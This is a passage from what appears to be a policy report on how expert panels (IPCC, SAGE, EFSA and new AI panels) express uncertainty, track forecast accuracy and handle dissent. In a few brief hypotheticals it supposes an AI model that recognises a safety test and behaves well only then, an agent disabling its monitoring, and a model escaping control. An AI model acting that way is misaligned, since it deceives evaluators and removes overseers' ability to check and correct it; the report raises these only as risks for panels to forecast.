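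They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That phrase is accurate, but it would be true whether the testers thought such help was almost certain or merely possible.

The summary of the United Nations report warns that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It also says that AI-assisted screening of scientific papers "may have reduced workloads by roughly 60%" in some research settings. It therefore uses "may" for both a possible catastrophe and a saving that somebody has tried to measure. A panel member who put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and another who put it at 40% could both have signed the first statement. The report says that it represents a "broad consensus" and that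 members need not endorse every point, so readers cannot tell how much members disagreed about a given warning.

Officials who read "may" or "could" will supply a number of their own, and Budescu's experiments suggest that readers' numbers vary widely. A range such as 1–20% for the probability of losing control of AI would at least show them how unsure the experts are. Panels do have reasonable grounds for avoiding numbers. A single figure of 7% would look more scientific than it is, and newspapers would repeat it without the reservations. Under the IPCC's rules, authors should not assign even a level of confidence when a process is poorly known. Where panel members cannot agree on any range, "limited evidence, low agreement" gives readers much more information than "could".

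Both AI panels could limit numerical estimates to selected findings. The UN Panel could choose its ten most important findings, have members estimate each one privately before and after discussion, and print the range of estimates beside the text. The EU panel could do the same in a qualified alert, since the regulation lets members add any information they consider relevant. The AI Office would find it harder to close an alert without explanation if the alert stated that most members put the chance of serious harm within a year between 5% and 15% than if it stated only that harm was possible.

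## How accurate past panels have been

Few past panels can be checked for accuracy, because most advice has no date or number attached and governments often act on it, which changes the outcome. People can compare an estimate with later events if it gives a probability and a time period, such as a 5% to 15% chance of serious harm within a year. The best records come from climate science, the Covid-19 pandemic and, more recently, AI forecasting.

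### Fifty years of warming projections

Climate scientists have the longest record. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections, the oldest from 1970, with the temperatures measured after each was published. The 17 included the main projections from the IPCC's first three reports. Ten matched the observed warming within the margin of error, four showed too much warming and three too little.

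Modellers can misjudge how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, or how much gas people will emit. The second mistake is about economics and politics, not physics, so the researchers separated the two. They divided each model's warming by its forcing, meaning the change in the Earth's energy balance that drives the warming, in watts per square metre. They then multiplied the result by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

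implied warming per doubling = 3.7 × change in temperature ÷ change in forcing

When they compared this number with the same calculation for the real world, 14 of the 17 projections matched.

The best-known case, which critics have often cited as a failure, is James Hansen's 1988 projection for NASA. The scenario he thought most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%, partly because it assumed that climate forcing would grow 27% faster than it did. The model overestimated the warming per unit of forcing by only about a fifth (1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21), which is within the uncertainty of the measurements.

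This is strong evidence, because nobody in 1988 could adjust a model to fit the temperatures of 2017. However, it mostly tests models, not the panels that interpret them, and global temperature is one of the easier things to predict. Some early successes were also lucky. Several models from the 1970s responded too strongly to carbon dioxide because they ignored the time the deep ocean takes to warm, but they also left out other greenhouse gases, and the two mistakes roughly cancelled out. An AI panel whose forecast comes true should still check whether its reasons were right.

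### Do climate assessments err on the side of caution?

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that scientific assessments are consistently biased towards caution, not towards alarm as climate sceptics allege. They think scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because they value restraint, and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one.

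Brysse and colleagues' main evidence is a set of earlier comparisons between IPCC projections and measurements. In 2001 the IPCC projected that seas would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 they rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer sea ice shrank faster than in any of the models the IPCC assessed in 2007. None of the IPCC's projections had yet included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release. But the comparisons overlap, and Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that the first IPCC report overestimated warming.

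Brysse and colleagues also describe what can happen to scientists who raise a false alarm. In February 1992 NASA warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. The chemistry was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said it would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". A hole comparable to some over Antarctica did open over the Arctic in 2011. Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for being too calm.

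Their most direct evidence comes from interviews. Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, told them that scientists' best guesses for many climate outcomes were worse than the figures in recent IPCC reports. If he was right, the bias entered when scientists wrote their opinions down. But this is one scientist's impression, and nobody had recorded the private estimates beforehand.

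In *The best case for worst case scenarios* (2019), Gavin Schmidt, a climate modeller who also worked on the study of past projections, thought the examples showed that scientists prefer things they can calculate, not that they avoid drama. He pointed to colleagues who had confidently predicted the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice, or imminent global cooling, on weak evidence. Another climate scientist, signing as Stefan, replied beneath the article that such people were exceptions. He wrote that anyone who makes a dramatic prediction risks ridicule, and that a group that must agree on a text will probably drift towards what most members can accept.

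Newer data weaken the case for a general bias. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* reports that two Tulane researchers compared mid-1990s projections with three decades of satellite measurements. According to heise online's *Climate change*, the IPCC's most likely value was a rise of 8 centimetres, and the satellites recorded 9. The projection underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by 2 centimetres, so its other parts together must have been about 1 centimetre too high. Hausfather and colleagues likewise found no systematic error in temperature projections.

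The caution therefore seems concentrated in processes that climate models represented badly, above all the behaviour of ice, part of which the IPCC left out of its 2007 sea-level figures. Schmidt's explanation fits this pattern better than a general dislike of drama does. AI panels have good tests of coding ability but poor tests of whether an AI model would resist control, so the same habit would lead them to say less about the danger of losing control.

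### How a false claim about glaciers passed review

The IPCC's most famous mistake was an exaggeration. Its 2007 report on the effects of climate change put the likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035, "and perhaps sooner", at "very high" if warming continued at its current rate. Its source was a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF, which was not peer reviewed. The next sentence of the IPCC report instead predicted that the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. In *Science* in 2010, Graham Cogley and colleagues traced those areas to an older document, which covered all the glaciers outside the polar regions and gave the year as 2350.

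The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review by a body that represents national science academies, used the IPCC's records to reconstruct how this happened. Six experts had reviewed the section in the first draft, and none criticised it. Two reviewers of the second draft did:

- One noticed that the glaciers could not both vanish and still cover 100,000 square kilometres. The authors' note reads "Missed to clarify this one", and they left the text as it was.
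- The other wrote that some large glaciers in the western Himalaya seemed to be growing, and named papers to consult. The authors replied that they had been unable to get hold of them.

The Indian government also objected to the conclusion in the draft summary for policymakers, calling it "very drastic" and asking for it to be referenced or deleted. The final summary was shorter and worded differently, but the claim stayed in the full report.

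More reviewers would probably not have helped. The chapter on Asia, where the claim appeared, received 1,553 comments on its two drafts, and the authors had to answer them all on a tight schedule. Reviewers had raised useful objections, but nobody made sure the authors dealt with them. That was the job of the review editors, whom the working group's own leaders had chosen.

In January 2010 the IPCC (2010) admitted that the estimates were "poorly substantiated" and that it had not properly applied its own standards of evidence. It stood by its broader conclusion, which did not depend on the date, that the region's glaciers would keep losing ice. A review by the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency also left the report's main findings intact. One bad paragraph in 938 pages is weak evidence about the rest, but readers could not have known in advance which one it was.

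The InterAcademy Council recommended that the IPCC's review editors list the most serious objections to each chapter, and that authors answer those in detail and the rest briefly. It also wanted the IPCC to mark sources that had not been peer reviewed. It found that authors had attached "high confidence" to statements too vague to refute.

The IPCC then revised its review procedures and its guidance on uncertainty, set up an executive committee, and in 2011 adopted a protocol for correcting errors. It rejected the proposal to elect an executive director. According to an IPCC (2024) fact sheet, the current leaders of the relevant working group decide by consensus whether an alleged error needs action, consulting the lead authors where appropriate. If the leaders cannot agree, the IPCC's chair appoints at least three experts who did not help draft the text. The procedure is sensible, but it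 involves outsiders only when the leaders disagree. Nobody appears to have measured whether the reforms reduced the number of errors.

An AI panel could adopt the list of serious objections with little extra work. The list would be especially useful when a panel has only a few months to write a report, because that is when authors are most tempted to skip difficult comments.

### What SAGE estimated in March 2020

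SAGE had to judge the speed of a new epidemic within weeks, and underestimated it. But its modellers were right at the start of March 2020 about whether the virus was spreading. *Domesticating models*, a study of how the British media and government used Covid models, quotes their view that sustained transmission was "highly likely" to be under way in the UK already and "almost certain" in the coming weeks.

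They were less accurate about how fast the virus was spreading. SAGE's minutes of 16 March recorded that cases "may be doubling in number every 5-6 days" (quoted on the blog julesandjames, 2023). Two days later the Chief Medical Officer used the same figure in a paper for the prime minister (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023). London had 800 intensive care beds, with just over 100 occupied by Covid patients, and the paper's forecast was that they would be full in 15 days. Going from 100 patients to 800 takes three doublings, or 15 days if each takes five days. If each took three days, the beds would be full in nine, on 27 March instead of 2 April.

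On 20 March 2020, SAGE's modelling group, SPI-M-O, put the doubling time for intensive care cases at three to five days in its *Consensus view on Covid-19*. The true figure was closer to three. In *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) found that confirmed cases across Europe had doubled about every three days before governments intervened. Hospital admissions in Italy grew at a similar rate, so increased testing cannot easily explain the result. Over two weeks, an epidemic grows about sevenfold if it doubles every five days and about 25-fold if it doubles every three.

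The slower figure came largely from early Chinese data. Pellis and colleagues also explain why British data did not correct it sooner. From 13 March, people with symptoms were told to stay at home and were tested only if they later needed hospital care. An infected person took at least nine days on average to appear in the figures, and cases could have grown eightfold in that time.

Some modellers had a better estimate at the time. According to *Epidemic interventions*, a later article on epidemic modelling, Imperial College's model used a doubling time of five days, while researchers in Manchester argued for about three. Pellis and several co-authors worked in Manchester, so their paper partly vindicates their own position, but data from many countries support it.

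The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that containment had failed by 12 March, but that the experts did not advise a change of policy because they did not know how widely the virus had spread, the BBC reported. The inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* says that by 13 March it was clear there were several times as many cases as previously estimated. The inquiry thought the lockdown of 23 March should have come a week earlier. The chair's statement on the *Module 2 Report* says this would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The inquiry also thought that voluntary measures before 16 March might have made a lockdown unnecessary, according to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*.

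The figure of 23,000 came from modelling at Imperial College. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the inquiry of presenting speculation as fact. They are right that nobody can observe a lockdown that did not happen, so the figure should have a wide margin of error. It is much more certain that locking down a week earlier would have saved lives, because a week matters a great deal when infections double every few days.

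### Why a scenario is not a forecast

The inquiry's figure is a scenario, as were many of the numbers that made headlines during the pandemic. Unlike a forecast, which predicts what will happen, a scenario describes what would happen under certain assumptions, and the people who produce it need not think those assumptions likely.

In March 2020, Imperial College estimated that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die if neither the government nor the public did anything about the virus. Both did a great deal, so the much lower death toll doesn't show whether the estimate was right.

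On 21 September 2020 Patrick Vallance, the UK Government Chief Scientific Adviser, showed a chart in which Covid cases doubled every week and reached about 50,000 a day by 13 October. He said it was not a prediction, but many people treated it as one. The UK confirmed about 17,000 cases on 13 October, although tests missed many infections. Vallance also said that 50,000 cases a day would lead to more than 200 deaths a day by mid-November, when the actual number was about 400.

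In December 2021, as the Omicron variant spread, SAGE's modellers published scenarios in which, without new restrictions, hospital admissions in England peaked at between 3,000 and 10,000 a day. The government added none, so the scenarios' main condition held, which made this a fairer test. This time the scenarios were too pessimistic, and admissions peaked at fewer than 2,500 a day. Omicron turned out to be milder than the modellers had assumed, and many people had cut down on socialising anyway.

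Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling group, said at the time that the modellers generally modelled what officials asked for, and that officials were mainly interested in situations that would require a decision. That is a reasonable way to prepare for an emergency, but it means the published scenarios tend to be the bad ones, and their average is not an estimate of what is likely. A panel could prevent much of the confusion by giving a rough probability that each scenario's assumptions will hold. It could later rerun the model using what people actually did, much as Hausfather and colleagues did for the climate.

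### Experts and the public in April 2020

In April 2020, Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter surveyed 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public. Each person made four predictions about the COVID-19 pandemic's effects by the end of the year, including how many people in the UK would die. For each prediction, they also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

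| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Median prediction of UK deaths (actual: about 75,000) | 30,000 | 25,000 |
| Share of ranges that contained the answer (ideal: 75%) | 44% | 12% |

The experts did better than the public, and better than the quarter of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test. They were only slightly better at predicting deaths. They were much better at judging how little they knew, but were still badly overconfident. Four questions about one pandemic are a small sample, and a second wave that few people expected in April would have made several answers less accurate at once. Most of these experts also answered a survey alone, without the discussion and data that members of SAGE had.

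### Experts' forecasts of AI progress

AI forecasters have mostly been surprised by how fast capabilities improved. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict AI's best score in June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition math problems. They expected about 13%, and the result was 50%.

The largest test so far is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI and other possible causes of catastrophe exchanged arguments for several months and made predictions for dates from 2024 to 2100. In 2025 the institute published a follow-up on the questions that had been answered by then. The follow-up included the probabilities that participants gave to four AI results that occurred by mid-2025.

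| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. But all four results depended on how quickly language models improved, so someone who misjudged that would get all four wrong. On short-term questions across every subject in the tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate.

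The tournament's long-term estimates differed much more. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for the median AI expert. Participants who had predicted the near future well were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction than the others, so the short-term results did not show whom to believe. The surprise over AI's abilities is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' slow timelines, but a weaker reason to distrust their extinction estimate, which also depends on how well people will control the systems.

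The institute now also surveys a standing panel of more than 300 AI experts, with new questions every month. The panel has little track record so far, because it published its first results only in November 2025 and many of its questions concern 2030 or 2040. Unlike the tournament, it should eventually provide a series of forecasts from the same people, which would show how quickly they learn from their mistakes.

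A simpler way to forecast progress in 2026 was to extend a past trend. In March 2025, METR estimated that the best AI model had about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person roughly an hour, and that the length of tasks models could complete at that success rate had been doubling every seven months. Three more doublings would bring it to eight hours in December 2026. The strongest public models now often finish day-long tasks, so the forecast was about right or a little low. This is only one trend over less than two years, but a panel that expects something very different from such a trend should have to explain why.

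Experts have also predicted change too early, especially about when people would use AI in place of human workers. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because computers would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still needed radiologists in 2021. Memorable failures like this are not a representative sample, because people rarely collect the unremarkable predictions that came true. Still, they suggest that a panel should forecast a model's test scores separately from its effects in the world.

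### What a panel can learn about rare catastrophes

Even a panel that has predicted test scores well gets almost no feedback on the risks that matter most. Suppose one group of experts puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then 99% by the first group's estimate and 90% by the second's. If a reader began with equal trust in both groups, ten such years would raise the first group's share of that trust to only about 52%. And if a warning leads a government to prevent a catastrophe, the panel may appear to have exaggerated.

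Jackson and colleagues take as a model the American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, which broke a reactor accident into smaller failures, such as a stuck valve or an operator's mistake, that analysts could estimate separately. The study estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. When part of a core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, American power reactors had been running for a total of roughly 500 years, so the study's figure implied about a 2.5% chance of such an accident by then. One accident cannot prove that the estimate was too low, but operators' mistakes played a large part in this one, and they are harder to predict than worn-out parts. Jackson and colleagues note that AI failures are harder still to predict, because analysts cannot list in advance the ways in which a general-purpose system might fail.

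Breaking a disaster into steps gives a panel forecasts it can check, since the early steps are more common than the disaster. Members could forecast how many serious incidents AI companies will report in the next year, whether outside testers will reproduce a company's safety result, or whether an agent will disable its monitoring in ordinary use. Each forecast needs a date, a probability and a named source for judging the outcome. No one could score "Models will become harder to oversee", or many of the statements that IPCC authors once labelled "high confidence".

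The usual measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A member who gives 80% to something that happens scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.64. Lower scores are better, and an answer of 50% always scores 0.25.

A panel would need to collect many such forecasts before drawing conclusions about its accuracy. If it gives 20 independent events an 80% chance each, about 16 should happen, but a well-calibrated panel would still see 12 or fewer about 3% of the time. Forecasts about AI also tend to fail together, as the tournament showed, so 20 of them may provide no more information than a few independent ones. The panel should therefore spread its questions over different subjects, including how companies and regulators will behave.

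Members may fear making a public mistake, particularly if they hope for another term, so the panel could publish only its combined forecasts and give each member their own scores in private. Someone outside the panel should decide which forecasts came true, because members who worded a question loosely will be tempted to read it in their own favour.

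## How panels handle disagreement

A combined forecast can hide disagreement among panel members. The average is 10% if every member puts the chance of a serious AI incident near 10%, but also if half put it at 1% and half at 19%. A minister should treat the second result differently, because at least half of that panel is badly wrong and it may be worth paying for more research before deciding. The minister will learn of the split only if the rules allow the panel to report it.

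### Five ways to report a divided panel

According to United Nations University (2025), formal methods for reaching scientific consensus emerged in the late 1950s and 1960s. Panels now have five main ways to deal with disagreement, and many use more than one.

| Method | What readers learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus text | What every member can accept | How strongly members hold it, and what they cut to reach it |
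| Majority vote | Which side was larger, and by how much if the panel publishes the count | Each side's reasons |
| Reported range | How far apart members are | Who holds which view, and why |
| Minority opinion | The dissenters' reasons | How many silent members have doubts |
| Outside challenge | What people with other assumptions think | Whether the challengers have seen the same evidence |

A consensus text is easy to quote and hard for a government to dismiss as one faction's view. But members who disagree can often reach consensus by choosing wording vague enough for all of them to sign. Voting avoids this vagueness, though unless the panel publishes the count, readers cannot tell a finding that passed by 31 votes to 29 from a unanimous one.

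Minority opinions give readers the most information because the dissenters must explain their reasoning. The clearest drawback is that a company can quote the one member who rejected a finding it dislikes, and newspapers may give that member as much space as the other 59. This is a reason to print the number of dissenters beside their argument, but a weak reason to suppress the argument, since the company may well hear of it anyway.

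Voting rules borrowed from diplomacy do not suit scientific findings. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) justifies its two-thirds rule partly by the General Assembly's practice on important questions. A two-thirds vote shows that most countries will accept a text, but it is weak evidence that the text is true, particularly if the voters have all relied on the same few sources.

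### Why 60 opinions can be worth about three

Agreement among many experts is strong evidence only if their errors would be independent. Suppose all 60 members of the EU panel think a model is safe because they trust the same test, but the model recognised the test and behaved well only because of it. All 60 would be wrong for the same reason, and asking another 60 people who trust the test would not help.

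Statisticians can express this as an effective number of independent opinions:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of experts and r is the average correlation between their errors. If r is 0, one expert's error doesn't help predict another's, and if r is 1, they all make the same error.

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how far the average tends to stray from the truth. If each expert's error has variance σ² and each pair of errors has correlation r, the average of n experts' estimates has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n. For m independent experts, the variance is σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number.

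| Number of experts | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| 60 | 60 | 8.7 | 3.2 |
| 600 | 600 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

With a correlation of 0.3, a panel of 60 is equivalent to about 3.2 independent experts. Adding more people can never raise that number above 1 divided by the correlation, or about 3.3. A panel of 20 with a correlation of 0.1 is equivalent to 6.9 independent experts, more than twice as many. Whoever appoints a panel should therefore worry less about its size than about whether its members learned their subject in different places and from different evidence.

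The formula treats all experts as equally skilled and describes an average of separate estimates, so it ignores discussion, in which one member who spots a flaw in a test can persuade all the others. Nobody appears to have measured r for an AI panel, so 0.3 is only an illustration, though not an implausible one. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters and AI experts both gave low probabilities to four AI results that then occurred, so both groups erred in the same direction. A panel that already sets its members test questions could use the answers to estimate its own r with almost no extra work.

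AI researchers could easily make the same mistakes, because many trained in the same few laboratories and read the same preprints, and they depend on the same companies for access to models. The panels also share members. Yoshua Bengio leads or helps to lead two of them and sits on the third. Two other members of the UN Panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report.

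Panels pick up ideas from each other through these links. Bengio and colleagues built their 2026 Safety Report around the "evidence dilemma", the problem of acting too early or too late. Five months later, the United Nations report made the same dilemma the main takeaway of its governance chapter and cited the Safety Report as its source. The idea may well be right, but a diplomat who read both reports and took them as independent support for it would be counting one source twice.

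### The case for sharing members

Some overlap in membership between panels has practical benefits. Few people understand frontier models well enough to assess them, so a rule against serving on two panels would leave one panel with weaker members. Someone who serves on both can also notice when the panels use "loss of control" to mean different things or are about to duplicate work. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their second report to risks at the frontier of AI, partly to complement the UN Panel, and dropped topics such as bias, privacy and copyright. This division is probably easier to maintain because the same person leads one body and co-chairs the other.

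The leaders of the EU bodies coordinate without sharing members. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the EU panel's chair and vice-chair met both the AI Board and the AI Act's Advisory Forum to look for ways to work together. Meetings like these can give panels much of the benefit of shared members. A sensible compromise would let people serve on several panels but have a different person lead each, and would require a panel to disclose when it supports a claim with a document its own members wrote.

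### What groups do with information only one member has

A panel with varied members gains little if they never tell one another what they know. In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every student had read all the information, 83% of the groups chose the candidate with the most good qualities. In other groups, each student saw only some of that candidate's good points. The four students together still had all the information, but fewer than one in four of these groups chose the best candidate. The students mostly discussed what they all already knew.

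Arithmetic explains much of this. If each person who knows a fact has a probability p of mentioning it, a fact that n people know comes up with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 30%, a fact that all four students know has a 76% chance of coming up, while a fact that only one knows has a 30% chance. The gap is much wider in a large meeting where most people speak little. With 60 members and a p of 5%, a fact that everyone knows has a 95% chance of coming up, compared with 5% for a fact that only one member knows.

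In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod pooled 65 studies and found that groups whose information was divided among their members were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which everyone had all of it. Most participants were strangers working on invented problems for about an hour, and specialists who know each other's fields may do better because they know whom to ask about each subject. The EU panel's rules create this problem, however, because only the rapporteur and two contributors may read the company documents the panel obtains. A chair can reduce the damage by asking each of the three, before general discussion, what they have learned that the rest of the panel could not know.

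Disagreement can help a group reach the right decision. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) asked 135 groups of three people to choose one of four job applicants. The groups could identify the best applicant only by pooling what each member knew. Groups whose members all initially favoured the same wrong applicant hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began divided did significantly better, even when no member initially favoured the best applicant, and better still when one did. A single dissenter helped as much as a three-way split. The researchers attributed the benefit mainly to longer and more intense discussion, and partly to fairer treatment of the information.

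This is a good argument for collecting members' views in private before a meeting, as the Delphi and IDEA procedures do, so that the chair can see where the panel is divided and start there. It is also an argument against appointing only people who already agree. But the experiments had a correct answer that the researchers had chosen in advance, so they cannot show that dissent helps a panel estimate something nobody knows.

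### How readers react when experts disagree

Panels often hide their disputes because they fear losing the public's trust, and the fear has some basis. In a 2014 survey experiment, Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that even modest dissent among scientists reduced Americans' support for an environmental policy. In 2020 Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed experiments on scientific uncertainty and found that reports of disagreement among experts tended to harm belief and trust, while ranges and margins of error had neutral or positive effects.

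A false appearance of agreement can also damage trust. In an online trial that Eleonore Batteux and colleagues published in 2022, British participants read an announcement about a Covid vaccine that was either confident or open about uncertainty, and then read conflicting information. The conflicting information reduced trust more among those who had read the confident announcement. AI panels should expect their readers to meet conflicting information often, because prominent AI researchers argue in public almost daily.

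Overall, the studies support presenting a disagreement as a range with the reasons for it, such as "between 2% and 20%, mainly because members differ over whether current monitoring would work". This gives officials the information they need and is less likely to look like a quarrel. However, nearly all this research measured how ordinary readers reacted to short texts. A regulator deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know about a dispute even if learning of it lowers their opinion of the panel.

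### How the ice sheets fell out of a forecast

The IPCC's 2007 report shows what can happen when a panel publishes only what its members can agree on. In 2012, Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Michael Oppenheimer reconstructed the episode from interviews and IPCC documents.

The IPCC's 2001 report said that a major loss of ice from the West Antarctic ice sheet was very unlikely before 2100. In 2002 the Larsen B ice shelf in Antarctica broke up within weeks, and the glaciers behind it sped up. Glaciers in Greenland were also accelerating. The computer models of the time did not reproduce such rapid changes, so the IPCC could no longer rely on them for its next report, but its scientists could not agree on a replacement estimate.

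The IPCC's 2007 report handled disagreement about how fast ice sheets would flow into the sea by leaving rapid changes out of its main sea-level projections. The table in the summary gave a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, "excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". The text added that faster ice flow might raise the upper figures by 10 to 20 centimetres, that larger values were possible, and that scientists understood too little to give an upper limit. A careful reader would have seen what was left out. But the range in the 2001 report had gone up to 88 centimetres, so a hurried reader would have seen the worst case fall just as scientists had become more worried about the ice.

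O'Reilly and colleagues attribute the outcome partly to new evidence and partly to organisation. Several chapters covered different aspects of the ice sheets, many authors were new, and the way the IPCC chose and grouped them made it harder to form a joint judgement. Oppenheimer was not neutral, since he was himself an IPCC author and had argued publicly that the search for consensus played down extreme outcomes. But the published table itself supports his main point, because it shows that the number covered only the part of the problem on which the authors agreed.

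The report could have printed several experts' estimates for the ice with a warning that they conflicted. The IPCC did something close to this in 2021, when it issued a separate, low-confidence statement on extreme sea-level rise. An AI panel will also be tempted to leave out estimates that its members dispute. They will find it much easier to agree on the trend in coding scores than on the chance that a model escapes control, and if the summary gives a number only for the coding trend, readers may plan for that alone.

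### SAGE's agreed view and its critics

SAGE gave British ministers one agreed view during the Covid-19 pandemic. Its modelling group, SPI-M-O, collected estimates from teams at several universities and then wrote a consensus statement. This is useful in an emergency, when a prime minister doesn't have time to resolve disagreements between epidemiologists.

The procedure could hide disagreements such as the one over the epidemic's doubling time. SAGE's minutes of mid-March 2020 gave the slower estimate, although modellers in Manchester argued for a much faster one. If the minutes had given both figures and named the teams behind them, ministers might still have waited, but they would have known that the experts disagreed about how much time was left.

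Critics also objected to the membership of SAGE and its groups, which included many disease modellers and clinical academics but few people who had run local contact tracing or fought epidemics in East Asia. In October 2021, two House of Commons committees concluded that the early agreement between scientists and ministers indicated a degree of groupthink and had made Britain less open to methods that were working abroad.

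The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the word "groupthink" in 1972 to describe groups whose members value agreement so highly that they stop testing their ideas. In its first report, published in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that groupthink had often undermined advice on pandemic preparation, which had concentrated on influenza. Advisers had lacked the freedom to dissent, and few outsiders challenged them. The inquiry recommended that the governments of the UK bring in "red teams" from outside the civil service to attack the evidence and assumptions behind a plan. In its second report, on decisions during the pandemic, it recommended that SAGE recruit experts openly.

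Janis built his theory of groupthink on case studies of famous failures, and laboratory tests of it have had mixed results, so the diagnosis deserves some caution. People also seldom apply the label to committees that agree quickly and turn out to be right. The remedy of appointing challengers has slightly better support, but it works best when they sincerely disagree. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people who sincerely held a minority view stimulated more and better ideas in a group than people assigned to play devil's advocate. A panel should therefore fill a red team with real sceptics instead of asking members who agree with the panel to argue against it.

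Independent SAGE, the group that David King set up in May 2020, acted as an uncommissioned red team. It broadcast its meetings, published its advice and recommended policies, above all that Britain should try to eliminate the virus. The government released the names of most of SAGE's participants, which it had kept secret, on the day King's group first met. The press had been demanding the list for weeks, so the group was only partly responsible for its release.

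Independent SAGE was less of an outsider than its name suggested. Susan Michie and Stephen Reicher, for example, advised both Independent SAGE and the official behavioural science group. It also wasn't reliably more accurate. In July 2021 it opposed lifting most of England's remaining restrictions, and confirmed infections then fell sharply for about two weeks, though they stayed high into the autumn. The similarity of its name to SAGE's confused some people, and its campaigning for particular policies made it easier for ministers to treat its scientific objections as political.

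Private challenges to a panel's advice have a different weakness, which is that their claims can go unchecked. On 20 September 2020, the day before SAGE shortlisted a brief lockdown, Boris Johnson held a video meeting with four scientists. Sunetra Gupta and Carl Heneghan opposed broad restrictions, John Edmunds of SAGE wanted tougher ones, and Anders Tegnell had led Sweden's response. It was reasonable for Johnson to want to hear the dispute, but the challengers had not had to submit their claims for checking beforehand, and the public learned of the discussion only later. Nobody can say whether it changed his decision. An AI regulator who wants a second opinion would do better to ask for it in writing, send it to the panel for a reply, and publish both.

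### EFSA's published dissents

The EU has had a working system for scientific dissent since 2002. Under its general food law, the panels of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) decide by a majority of their members, and the agency must record minority opinions and include them whenever it publishes the panel's opinion. An outvoted member can therefore put an argument before the Commission, the courts and the public without leaking it.

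Members seldom use their right to dissent, but it can matter. In 2009 two EFSA panels jointly assessed antibiotic-resistance genes used as markers in genetically modified plants. The majority thought harm to people or the environment was unlikely, but two members dissented because they thought the evidence did not justify so much confidence. The Commission then approved Amflora, a modified potato containing one of the genes, and Hungary sued. In 2013 the EU's General Court annulled the approval because the Commission had revised its proposal to rely on the new opinion but had not resubmitted it to the member states' committees. The court observed that the new opinion and its dissents expressed more uncertainty than earlier opinions, so the committees might have voted differently.

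The two dissenters, out of about 40 scientists, had not shown that the potato was dangerous, and the court decided the case on procedure. But their recorded dissent helped the court see that member states had lost a chance to consider it. A company could use a published dissent in the same way to challenge a restriction on an AI model. This is a real drawback of publishing dissents, but a regulator has a bigger problem if it cannot defend its decision against its own experts' doubts.

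EFSA must also look out early for conflicts between its opinions and those of other bodies. If the other body is an EU agency or a national authority, the two must either resolve the conflict or publish a joint document that explains the contested points and the gaps in the data. This second requirement did not apply to the dispute with IARC over glyphosate, because IARC is part of the World Health Organization.

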